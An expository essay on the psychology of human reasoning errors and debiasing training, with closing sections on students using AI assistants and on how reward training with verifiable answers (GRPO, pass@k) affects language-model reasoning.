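People were told that only one of several statements about a hand of cards was true, and 95% said the hand could contain an ace. It couldn't, because an ace would make two of the statements true. People imagine each statement being true without imagining the others being false. On a set of these illusory inferences, people were right 15% of the time, compared with 91% on similar problems that can be solved correctly while ignoring what is false. *Illusions in Reasoning* (2017) uses such errors to argue against philosophers who treat mistakes in reasoning as momentary lapses. Cohen could call the memory limit a performance limit, but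 people make these errors confidently, which doesn't suggest that they have lost track of a proof.

On this theory, people can reason better by learning strategies or by using aids that reduce the load on memory. Johnson-Laird describes problems that combine two "or" statements. When each "or" meant one option or the other but not both, about 75% of Princeton students reached the right conclusion. When each "or" allowed both, there were five possibilities instead of two, and fewer than 30% got it right. Diagrams that laid out the possibilities improved their reasoning.

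An inference that needed more mental models than another but was reliably easier would count against the theory. Johnson-Laird reports no reliable cases of this, but he is not a neutral judge. Thad Polk and Allen Newell, who also favoured mental models, explained individual differences on syllogisms better when their account left out the search for counterexamples. Johnson-Laird replies that syllogisms are a poor test of whether people search for counterexamples, and that people do write them down when they evaluate other arguments.

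A more general criticism is that people rarely treat premises as certain. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) treats probability as the right standard for most everyday inference. On a related account of "if", people suppose that the first part is true and then judge how likely the second part is. Inferring the test from the turbine could then be a good bet, if turbines rarely run for any other reason. *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani, 2024) now argues that no standard logic can underlie human reasoning, but it replaces logic with possibilities. Untrained people resist some valid inferences, such as "Ann is here, so Ann is here or Ben is here". Fiore's Carrie learned this rule from a truth table, and real people may need to be taught it too.

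### Belief bias

Beliefs about the world also affect judgements of logic. In an example from Kosourikhina and Handley, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Hardly anyone would accept that humans are flowers because humans need water, though that argument has the same invalid form. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

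In the classic experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Validity affected acceptance, so people weren't ignoring logic. But belief changed acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments, compared with 33 for valid ones.

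Mental models can explain this difference. In an experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, people read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers. When the second premise was that some of the gourmets are Italians, very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen are Italians. People seem to stop at the first model if they like its conclusion and look for a counterexample if they don't. That can't be the full explanation, because people rejected many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and valid arguments have no counterexamples. They may also have trouble building models of implausible situations.

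### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theories attribute belief bias to a conflict between fast and slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish rapid, autonomous Type 1 processes, which supply a default answer, from Type 2 processes, which can intervene. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and allow people to think about hypothetical situations. In the argument about roses, the default answer is to accept the familiar conclusion, and a person needs Type 2 processing to set that answer aside and examine the argument's form.

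In dual-process theory, the two kinds of processing and the limit on working memory are fixed, but much of what they work with is learned. *In two minds*, by Evans, describes the fast system as a collection that includes innate modules for handling input and knowledge people have learned about particular subjects. The slow system is distinctively human and related to general intelligence, which fits Stanovich and West's correlations. Evans and Stanovich later gave up the claim that there are two systems, because the properties supposed to separate them don't reliably occur together. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that their narrower theory still fails.

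De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that people often solve the standard problems just as readily without deliberation, which would count against the usual version of the theory. One such problem offers a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% rather than 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the traditional view, only deliberation could lead them to the small tray.

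Researchers test this by asking people to answer twice, first immediately, under time pressure or while memorising something else, and then with as much time as they like. People whose final answer is right usually got it right the first time. In one large study of many such tasks, preventing deliberation reduced accuracy only from 62% to 52%. Even people who answer wrongly tend to be slower and less confident than on versions where the intuitive answer is correct, as if they had some sense of the right answer.

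De Neys adds that the traditional view can't explain how people know when to deliberate. If only slow thinking can produce the correct answer, a person would have to think slowly to discover that the fast answer conflicts with it. In his revision, fast thinking can produce both answers, with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂ between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

Deliberation begins when the uncertainty, *U*, rises above a threshold and stops when *U* falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If someone's intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.7 and their intuition for the small tray has a strength of 0.2, *U* is 0.5, so they choose the large tray without further thought. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, *U* is 0.9, so they deliberate. They might still choose wrongly, because people also use deliberation to find excuses for their first answer.

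On this account, the monitoring is built in, but the intuitions mostly come from practice. Children learn fractions slowly at school, and after enough exercises they compare ratios automatically. Lessons might therefore improve people's first answers as well as the answers they reach after thinking longer, and some training studies suggest that they do.

De Neys admits that nobody can rule out a little deliberation during the quick answer, since no theory specifies how many seconds deliberation takes. This makes the traditional view impossible to refute completely, but it weakens the evidence for his own view. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, argue that research on how people work out what others are thinking supports the traditional division. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects that tasks that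 set one process against another show little about how either works alone.

It is also unclear whether the quick answers involve any logic. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence for automatic logic included Handley and colleagues' finding that an argument's validity affects how believable people judge its conclusion to be. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) tested a simpler explanation, that people might prefer conclusions that repeat part of the conditional. The conclusion of a modus ponens argument does this, while that of an invalid counterpart such as "if *p* then *q*; *p*; so not *q*" doesn't.

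Affirming the consequent can help show whether people are responding to logic or to matching, because in "if *p* then *q*; *q*; so *p*" the conclusion matches the premises but the argument is invalid. The mismatched version, which concludes "not *p*", is also invalid, so someone sensitive only to logic should treat the two alike. But people found the matching conclusions more believable, much as they did with valid arguments. A short logic lesson then taught them to reject the matching fallacies when judging validity, but it hardly changed how believable they found the conclusions. In the second of two experiments, validity had a slightly larger effect than matching alone would explain, so people may also have some automatic sensitivity to logic.

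This weakens one of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's arguments for built-in rules. Reverberi and colleagues' experiment with hidden premises holds up better, because its effect ran only from *p* to *q*, whereas matching should work in both directions.

The finding also complicates the research on conflict. Experimenters class the argument about roses as a conflict between belief and logic. But if people's first impression is that the conclusion follows, they feel no conflict, and they should hesitate over the argument about humans instead. Kosourikhina and Handley point out that theorists now allow conflict between any two intuitions but still measure it as if one of them were logical.

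Matching can't explain the marble problem, which has no premises and conclusion to match. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports support for logical intuitions in a different task, where people guess someone's group from a description and the sizes of the groups. But Ghasemi and colleagues note that people could succeed at this task just by choosing the group with the larger number. De Neys has good evidence that people can answer correctly and quickly, but weaker evidence that they do so because they grasp logic or probability.

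### Whether thinking is worth the effort

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed the theory of resource rationality, start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. A rational person with a limited mind would choose the strategy with the highest expected reward after subtracting the value of the time and effort it uses. If a correct answer is worth *R*, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a strategy is correct with probability *p* and uses time and effort worth *c*, its net value is *pR* − *c*.

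Suppose a careful strategy is right 95% of the time and has a penalty of 0.30, while a quick one is right 75% of the time and has a penalty of 0.05.

| Payoff for a correct answer | Careful strategy | Quick strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.90 − 0.30 = 1.60 | 1.50 − 0.05 = 1.45 |

The quick strategy is better until the payoff reaches 1.25, and the careful one is better after that. So a person who answers "10 cents" in an unpaid survey may be using their time sensibly.

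Working out which strategy is best also takes effort, so a person who did it every time would gain little. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn from experience which strategies work best in which situations. In their theory, speed and memory are fixed, but strategies and the choice between them are learned. This gives the Apologists a definite formula, but it is also compatible with the Meliorist view, because someone may not yet have learned the best strategy they are capable of using.

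The theory implies that people should think harder when mistakes matter more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found this in an experiment on estimation, in which people tend to start from a number and adjust it. They adjusted further when errors were expensive and less when taking time was expensive. But Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) found that money did little to reduce several well-known reasoning errors. They offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that included the selection task and Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains the bat-and-ball problem. The students took about 40% longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

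Lieder and Griffiths could reply that the students had no better strategy available, so a larger prize wouldn't help. This is plausible for the selection task, but it shows how much the theory depends on assumptions about which strategies people have and how much effort each one takes. A researcher who chooses these assumptions after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look rational. The theory is much more informative when someone measures that effort in advance.

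### Reasoning with other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that psychologists have tested reasoning in the wrong setting. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and evaluate what others tell them. People are therefore biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own views, since a listener will object if the reasons are bad, but they are more demanding when they judge someone else's reasons. Mercier and Sperber treat these tendencies as built in. The topics, the quality of the arguments and the people someone reasons with can all vary, and the last of these makes a large difference to the result.

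The selection task supports them. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The students in Stich's account who defended their wrong choices could argue only with the experimenter.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested the difference between producing and judging reasons more directly. People solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then evaluated answers and explanations that they were told came from someone else. One of these was actually their own, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. The theory would be hard to defend if people had judged their own arguments just as strictly when they knew whose they were, or if groups did no better than their average member.

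A single person with a good argument can often win over a group that starts out unanimously wrong. Groups could also succeed by copying their most confident member, but that wouldn't explain this finding. Groups have the clearest advantage on problems whose answers can be demonstrated. On other problems, people who already agree may only give each other more reasons for the same opinion, as Mercier and Sperber themselves expect.

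The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test, because success in groups today is only indirect evidence about what reasoning evolved to do. Also, solitary reasoning isn't always poor. Johnson-Laird notes that people all over the world enjoy Sudoku, which requires long chains of deduction but doesn't involve persuading anyone.

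## How far training changes human reasoning

Even someone working alone at a computer can benefit from a good argument. A few written sentences can help, at least on the problem they explain. Psychologists have since tested how long such improvements last and whether they extend to other problems.

### Explaining one problem

In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) let people try the bat-and-ball problem and then explained it. They showed, without algebra, why the tempting answer gives the wrong total and the correct answer gives the right one. In a pilot study with 104 people, 21% solved the original problem, and 68% solved a new version right after the explanation.

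People who get the new version right may still think of the tempting answer first and then correct it, or they may now think of the right answer at once. To find out which, Boissin and colleagues used the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011 and which also produced De Neys's evidence on quick answers. People briefly saw a three-by-three grid with crosses in four squares, and had to remember the pattern while they read the problem and typed an answer within eight seconds. They then picked the pattern from four options and answered the problem again, with no time limit and no pattern to remember. Without a time limit, people typically take more than 30 seconds to solve the bat-and-ball problem, so eight seconds leaves little room for careful thought.

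The same researchers later used this method to study base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. Many of the Harvard staff and students who considered the medical-test problem made this mistake. In a simpler version, a study contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and a participant picked at random is brave. Many people guess that the participant is a fireman. But if 90% of firemen and only 30% of businessmen are brave, the study contains about 4 brave firemen and 299 brave businessmen, so the participant is far more likely to be a businessman.

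A further experiment dealt with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make about Linda. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) then taught French speakers to solve all three kinds of problem in one session of about an hour. In every experiment, a comparison group tried the same problems without the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | Answer | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
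|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball (90 people) | First | 8% | 54% | 5% | 11% |
| | Considered | 15% | 63% | 6% | 12% |
| Base rates (101 people) | First | 27% | 75% | 40% | 46% |
| | Considered | 54% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| Conjunctions (100 people) | First | 16% | 60% | 15% | 18% |
| | Considered | 5% | 63% | 10% | 14% |
| All three, in French (147 people) | First | 38% | 83% | 33% | 39% |
| | Considered | 52% | 84% | 43% | 44% |

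The explanations improved first answers about as much as considered ones. Among people helped by the bat-and-ball training, about three in four correct final answers followed a correct first answer. So the training did more than teach people to check their first answers. This fits De Neys's view that people's quick answers can improve with learning. But it doesn't quite show that they now see the answer without calculating, because someone who has just learned the method might work through it in eight seconds, even while remembering four crosses.

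People might also have learned a trick, such as halving the first number that comes to mind. Boissin and colleagues tested this with a variant in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The two balls together cost 30 cents, so one costs 15 cents. Halving the tempting answer of 60 cents gives the wrong answer, 30 cents. Trained people got 15% of their considered answers right before training and 42% after, while untrained people went from 6% to 14%. Many trained people had therefore learned more than the trick, though the trained group improved less than on the ordinary version.

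Boissin and colleagues conclude that the original mistake is one of performance rather than ability, since nobody could learn the necessary algebra from scratch in five minutes. Ghasemi and colleagues mention a similar finding by Hoover and Healy, whose participants did better on the bat-and-ball problem if they had first solved an equation with the same structure. These results are good evidence that most adults are already able to solve the problem. The evidence is weaker for everyone else, because about a third of the trained group still mostly answered wrongly after three explanations.

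The improvement fades, but slowly. Two months after training on bat-and-ball problems, 34 of the 47 people trained came back and tried new versions before receiving any more help. Their considered answers were 12% correct before training, 66% just after it and 52% two months later. Their first answers went from 6% to 58% and then to 40%. The people who came back hadn't started out better than the rest of the group, so the result probably isn't due to weaker ones dropping out. Considered answers about base rates held up better, falling from 87% just after training to 81% two months later, while those about conjunctions fell from 63% to 34%.

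Repeating the training helps more people benefit and helps the effects last. *Boosting debiasing* (2024) gave 120 adults two training sessions within a week, and by the end almost all of them had benefited. The effects were still there two months later. In Boissin and colleagues' study, some people who hadn't benefited from the first round began to answer correctly after a second.

Telling people whether their answers are right, without explaining why, does little to improve most people's reasoning. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave people 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, mixed with 15 easy problems, in three blocks. During the middle block, half of them learned after each answer whether it was right. On average, this feedback helped no significantly more than seeing the problem repeatedly. A few people did improve, and they had tended to hesitate more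 over the bat-and-ball problems from the start, as if they already suspected that something was wrong.

The same kind of feedback did help in two experiments that Khemlani and Moore report in *Evaluative feedback can improve deductive reasoning*. It may help only people who have another method to try. Someone who learns that 10 cents is wrong but knows no other way to approach the problem will probably subtract again next time.

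### Whether training carries over to other problems

If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second. Boissin and colleagues used questions like this to test whether bat-and-ball training had made people more careful in general, but trained people improved no more than untrained people on other trick questions or on simple arithmetic problems. Training also didn't transfer between base-rate problems and the conjunction fallacy, in either direction.

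Boissin and colleagues suggest that when training changes people's first answers, it may inevitably fail to carry over to other kinds of problems, because a quick answer depends on a link between one kind of problem and one operation. Strengthening that link wouldn't affect any other. But a short explanation of one problem is also a poor way to teach something general, and the researchers hadn't designed theirs to carry over.

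Adrian Owen and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale in 2010. For six weeks, 11,430 people trained online several times a week. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, another practised memory, attention and similar skills, and a third looked up answers to obscure questions. People got better at the tasks they practised, but the training groups showed no meaningful advantage on other tests, even closely related ones.

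Training that covers several kinds of problem has done better. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos about common biases, and found that both reduced bias, including on types of problem the training hadn't covered. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested one of these games on graduate business students in Paris. Players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that often bring out confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. After each episode, they learn how biased their decisions were and practise on problems that include Wason's selection task. The students played for 80 to 100 minutes.

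Separately, as part of an ordinary course, each student had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race or withdraw. Withdrawing had a definite cost, but racing risked an expensive engine failure. One graph gave the temperatures at which engines had failed, and it seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that an engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The exercise is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. That is a relative reduction of 19%. (One version of the paper's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

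This design's main strength is that the students didn't know anyone was testing them. The exercise wasn't on the syllabus, a different teacher ran it, and nobody mentioned any connection with the game. In many laboratory studies, people may use what they have just learned because they can tell the experimenter wants them to, but that doesn't explain the results here.

But the students chose when to play, so better decision makers might have signed up for earlier sessions. To test this, Sellier and colleagues looked at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the exercise, since they should have been more alike. The gap was even larger in this group, with 48.0% of trained students choosing to race compared with 72.7% of untrained students. The effect also remained after adjusting for grades and scores on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. Selection therefore seems an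 unlikely explanation, though random assignment would have ruled it out more firmly.

It is harder to rule out that the game simply made students more cautious. Withdrawing was the right decision, so more nervous students would also have done better, and the trained students were less confident. Sellier and colleagues analyzed the students' written justifications, and their results suggest that trained students did better because they used the evidence less one-sidedly. A second exercise in which racing was the right decision would have better distinguished these explanations. Even after training, most students chose to race.

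*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* found that training carried over to some extent among high school students. The lessons aimed to reduce causal illusions, in which people think one thing causes another although the two are unrelated. For example, people may credit a treatment without comparing treated and untreated patients. Six months later, the trained students were still less prone to the illusion on a task with a different set-up and subject matter. This transfer was fairly modest, though, because the new task still required the same comparison.

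The typical effect of such lessons is small. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average benefit was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), where *g* is roughly the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. None of the trials had a clearly low risk of bias in its methods, and the researchers found too little evidence to tell whether students reasoned better outside the classroom.

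### Longer courses

The best-known early evidence that training can change reasoning comes from Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986), who taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples are more reliable than smaller ones. People could learn the rule from an abstract statement or from worked examples, and they did best with both. A course that lasts for months can return to the same rule in many settings.

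In one experiment, researchers telephoned men taking a first statistics course and said they were conducting a sports survey. They asked why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that his exceptional first season was probably partly luck. At the start of the course, 16% of the men gave this kind of answer, compared with 37% at the end. For a question about why very high batting averages in the first two weeks never last, the figure rose from 50% to 70%. The men had no reason to connect the call with their course, so this is good evidence that people can apply a statistical rule they learned in class to everyday topics.

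The benefits of training don't spread evenly across subjects. Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sports or ability testing. Right after training, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better on the subject they had trained on, but they still did better on the other subject than people with no training.

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports much larger effects from a semester-long course. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. In one, a person who can choose one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Nearly all students see that this is a mistake, which commits them to the rule that one should compare a choice with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester, the teacher gave them harder cases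 and, when they missed one, reminded them of the rule they had already accepted.

The researchers compared 113 students in this course with 284 in other philosophy courses. Students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). The support was always weak or absent, so lower ratings were better.

| Mistake | Critical thinking course, start and end | Other courses, start and end | 16 months later, critical thinking and other |
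|---|---|---|---|
| Counting money or effort that nobody can recover as a reason to continue | 5.4, then 1.4 | 5.5, then 5.6 | 1.9 and 4.2 |
| Ignoring the alternatives | 5.4, then 2.2 | 5.4, then 5.7 | 2.3 and 5.0 |
| Forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 4.5, then 2.0 | 4.7, then 5.0 | 3.2 and 4.3 |
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.3, then 2.7 | 4.5, then 4.7 | 3.4 and 5.0 |
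| Gambler's fallacy | 2.2, then 2.2 | 2.3, then 2.7 | 1.9 and 2.5 |

The course didn't significantly affect the gambler's fallacy, probably because most students already rejected it. Students who had taken the course could have done well on the other four by distrusting every argument, so Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments whose premises did support their conclusions. Ratings of these two hardly changed, from 4.2 to 4.0 and from 6.1 to 5.9.

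These effects are several times the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. Students chose their own courses, one question tested each rule, and the same questions were used at the start and end of the semester. The questions after 16 months were new but had the same format, and only 94 students answered them, including 28 from the critical thinking course. Still, the two groups began at nearly the same level, so choice of course alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change in only one of them. The teaching method depends on students accepting the rule in easy cases, so they mostly learned when to apply it.

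### Logic and mathematics courses

The same approach might not work for deductive logic. In 1986, Patricia Cheng and colleagues tested students on versions of the selection task before and after a one-semester logic course. The course included about 40 hours of teaching and covered conditionals, but scores rose by only 3 percentage points. People use modus ponens easily without training, and the course apparently did little to help students recognise when a problem calls for harder related rules.

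Studying mathematics may change how people reason about "if" statements, even without any teaching about logic. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis (2013) followed students in England through a year of advanced school mathematics or English literature. They were testing the idea, which goes back to Plato, that mathematics improves thinking in general. The mathematics students' reasoning about "if" statements changed more than the literature students'.

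The mathematics students moved towards a reading of conditionals that only partly matches formal logic. Take the statement "if the test is to continue, the turbine is rotating". In formal logic, it counts as true whenever the test is not to continue. Under the reading the students moved towards, it is irrelevant in that case. A person who reads it this way and learns that the test is to continue concludes that the turbine is rotating, but draws no conclusion from any other starting point. They avoid both fallacies but also miss modus tollens, the valid inference from a stationary turbine to the conclusion that the test is not to continue.

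By the standard of formal logic, someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" and accepts all four inferences is right about two of them, while someone with the new reading is right about three. So the mathematics students came somewhat closer to that standard, but partly by exchanging one kind of error for another. Psychologists who doubt that formal logic is the right standard for everyday conditionals might not count the second kind as an error. The students also chose what to study, so those who took mathematics may have been more likely to develop in this way even without studying it.

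### Memory training and schooling

Rules and methods seem fairly easy to teach. General abilities, such as working memory (how much a person can keep in mind at once), may be more stable. According to many theories of reasoning, limited working memory causes errors, so increasing it would be a very efficient way to improve reasoning.

In the *n*-back task, a common working-memory exercise, people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that people who practised it for a few weeks did better on a test of abstract reasoning. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) later combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when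 the comparison group had also done some demanding activity, so that both groups expected to improve.

People can get much better at a memory exercise by finding tricks that suit it, such as grouping the items, but these tricks don't help with a syllogism. This is strong evidence against an easy, general way to increase the capacity for reasoning through practice, though it doesn't rule out other ways.

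School is the most plausible example of training that changes human reasoning. People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but people with higher scores also tend to stay longer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that used one of three designs to separate the effect of schooling from earlier ability.

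- Some studies compared people who had the same test score in childhood but went on to different amounts of schooling. An extra year was worth about 1.2 IQ points.
- Others used changes in the law that made a whole age group stay at school longer. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. These studies put the gain at about 2.1 points a year.
- Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. These studies found a gain of about 5.2 points.

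Intelligence tests have an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Even the lowest estimated gain would therefore be worthwhile if the gains from several years add up. The cut-off studies may give a high figure partly because they test children still at school, while the lessons are fresh. Studies using the other designs often tested people many years later and still found a benefit.

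It is less clear what the extra points represent. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of taking abstract puzzles seriously, all of which can raise scores on intelligence tests. A year of schooling might therefore improve many particular skills without changing any general ability behind them. This may make little difference to someone who needs to solve problems, since a wide enough range of new skills is hard to tell apart from greater general ability.

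### What heritability means

Intelligence is also substantially heritable, and people often take this to mean that education can't do much about it. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between people. In symbols,

*h*² = *V*(genes) / *V*(total),

where *V* is the variance, a measure of how much people differ.

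Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then any extra similarity between identical twins comes from their extra genetic similarity, and the simplest estimate is

*h*² = 2 × (*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)),

where *r* is the correlation between twins' scores. If the correlations are 0.80 and 0.50, for example, heritability is 0.60. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on about 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and found that the heritability of general intelligence rose from 41% at about age 9 to 66% at about age 17.

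A highly heritable trait can still change a great deal. Suppose genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in a class's test scores, and better teaching then adds ten points to every score. The differences between students stay the same, so heritability is still 80%. Height is also about 80% heritable in rich countries, yet South Korean women born in 1996 are about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because of better nutrition and health.

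Genes can also affect a trait through people's surroundings. A child who learns to read easily may read more, choose harder courses and make friends who do the same. Twin studies count the resulting gains as genetic, even though they depend on books and lessons.

Low heritability doesn't mean that experience produces a trait. Human genes ensure that nearly everyone develops two hands, and people with fewer have usually lost one in an accident, so the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero. The same would be true of a rule such as modus ponens if everyone were born with it, because there would be no variation to explain. Heritability is therefore useful for studying why some people reason better than others, but it can't show whether the basic rules of reasoning are innate.

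### Working with an AI assistant

Recent experiments have tested how people's own reasoning changes when a chatbot can do some of it for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4 scored 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes. Many of the students using GPT-4 asked it for the answers, and on a later exam without any help, their group scored 17% worse than the group with only books and notes.

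A third group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers without giving away the solutions. These students scored 127% better than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints removed most of the harm but didn't make students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. The experiment took place in 2023 and lasted only a few sessions, so it can't show what years of using much stronger systems would do.

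For *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had attempted the problems without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A tool can therefore improve a person's answers without improving their sense of when an answer is wrong.

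### Which parts of reasoning change, and by what means

The table pairs parts of reasoning with means of changing them, and the evidence is best for training people's procedures and habits. Explaining the bat-and-ball problem gave many people a better procedure. The critical thinking course and the detective game seem to have worked more on habit, by getting people to use a rule where they would otherwise have overlooked it. All of this training also gave people reasons, but none of the experiments separated the reasons from the demonstrations and exercises, so it is uncertain how much reasons alone could do.

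Practice alone has done little to improve reasoning procedures, and practising memory tasks has done little to increase capacity. Evidence from schooling reasonably supports the idea that training can increase capacity, provided that test scores measure it. AI assistants count as tools, and they extend what people can work out while the assistants are available.

There is much less evidence about whether training changes people's standards for reasoning. The mathematics students may have changed their view of what follows from an "if" statement, but Bishop and colleagues' course worked by appealing to rules that students were already willing to accept.

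## Whether training gives language models new reasoning or draws out what they have

Many people who learned to solve the bat-and-ball problem in five minutes must already have known the arithmetic it needs. Researchers suspect something similar about language models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) lists one model that solved 37% of a standard set of competition problems before reward training and 71% after it. The training may have given the model a new way to reason, or made it rely on methods it had previously used only occasionally. This is easier to study in models than in people in one respect, because researchers can keep a copy of the model from before its training and give it the same problem a thousand times.

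### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The training program picks a problem and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
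3. A checker gives an attempt 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some developers add a reward for laying out the answer properly.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the correct attempts become more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.
5. It moves on to another problem and repeats these steps.

The checker ignores the reasoning, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward.

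A popular version of this method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in the update is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If a model makes eight attempts and two are correct, each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about 8% of the time.

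Akgül and colleagues cite a proof by Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht that reward training helps only if the base model already succeeds reasonably often. This is a reason to expect such training to strengthen what a model can already do. But the model changes as it trains, and a success that was very unlikely at the start may become likely enough to be rewarded after the model has improved on easier problems. The proof therefore doesn't limit what a long course of training could achieve.

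Distillation doesn't have this limitation. It trains a model to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, so the weaker model can learn from solutions it would hardly ever have produced itself.

### Counting the tries

A model's usual score is the share of problems it solves at the first try. To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

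pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one with probability 0.05 per try and the other with probability 0.01. Training raises the first figure to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0. The table gives the average pass@*k* over the two problems.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
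| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one try, the trained model does fifteen times better. From 28 tries on, the base model does better, because it will eventually solve both problems, while the trained model will only solve one.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@*k* from a sample of *n* answers. If *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If one of ten answers is correct, for instance, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

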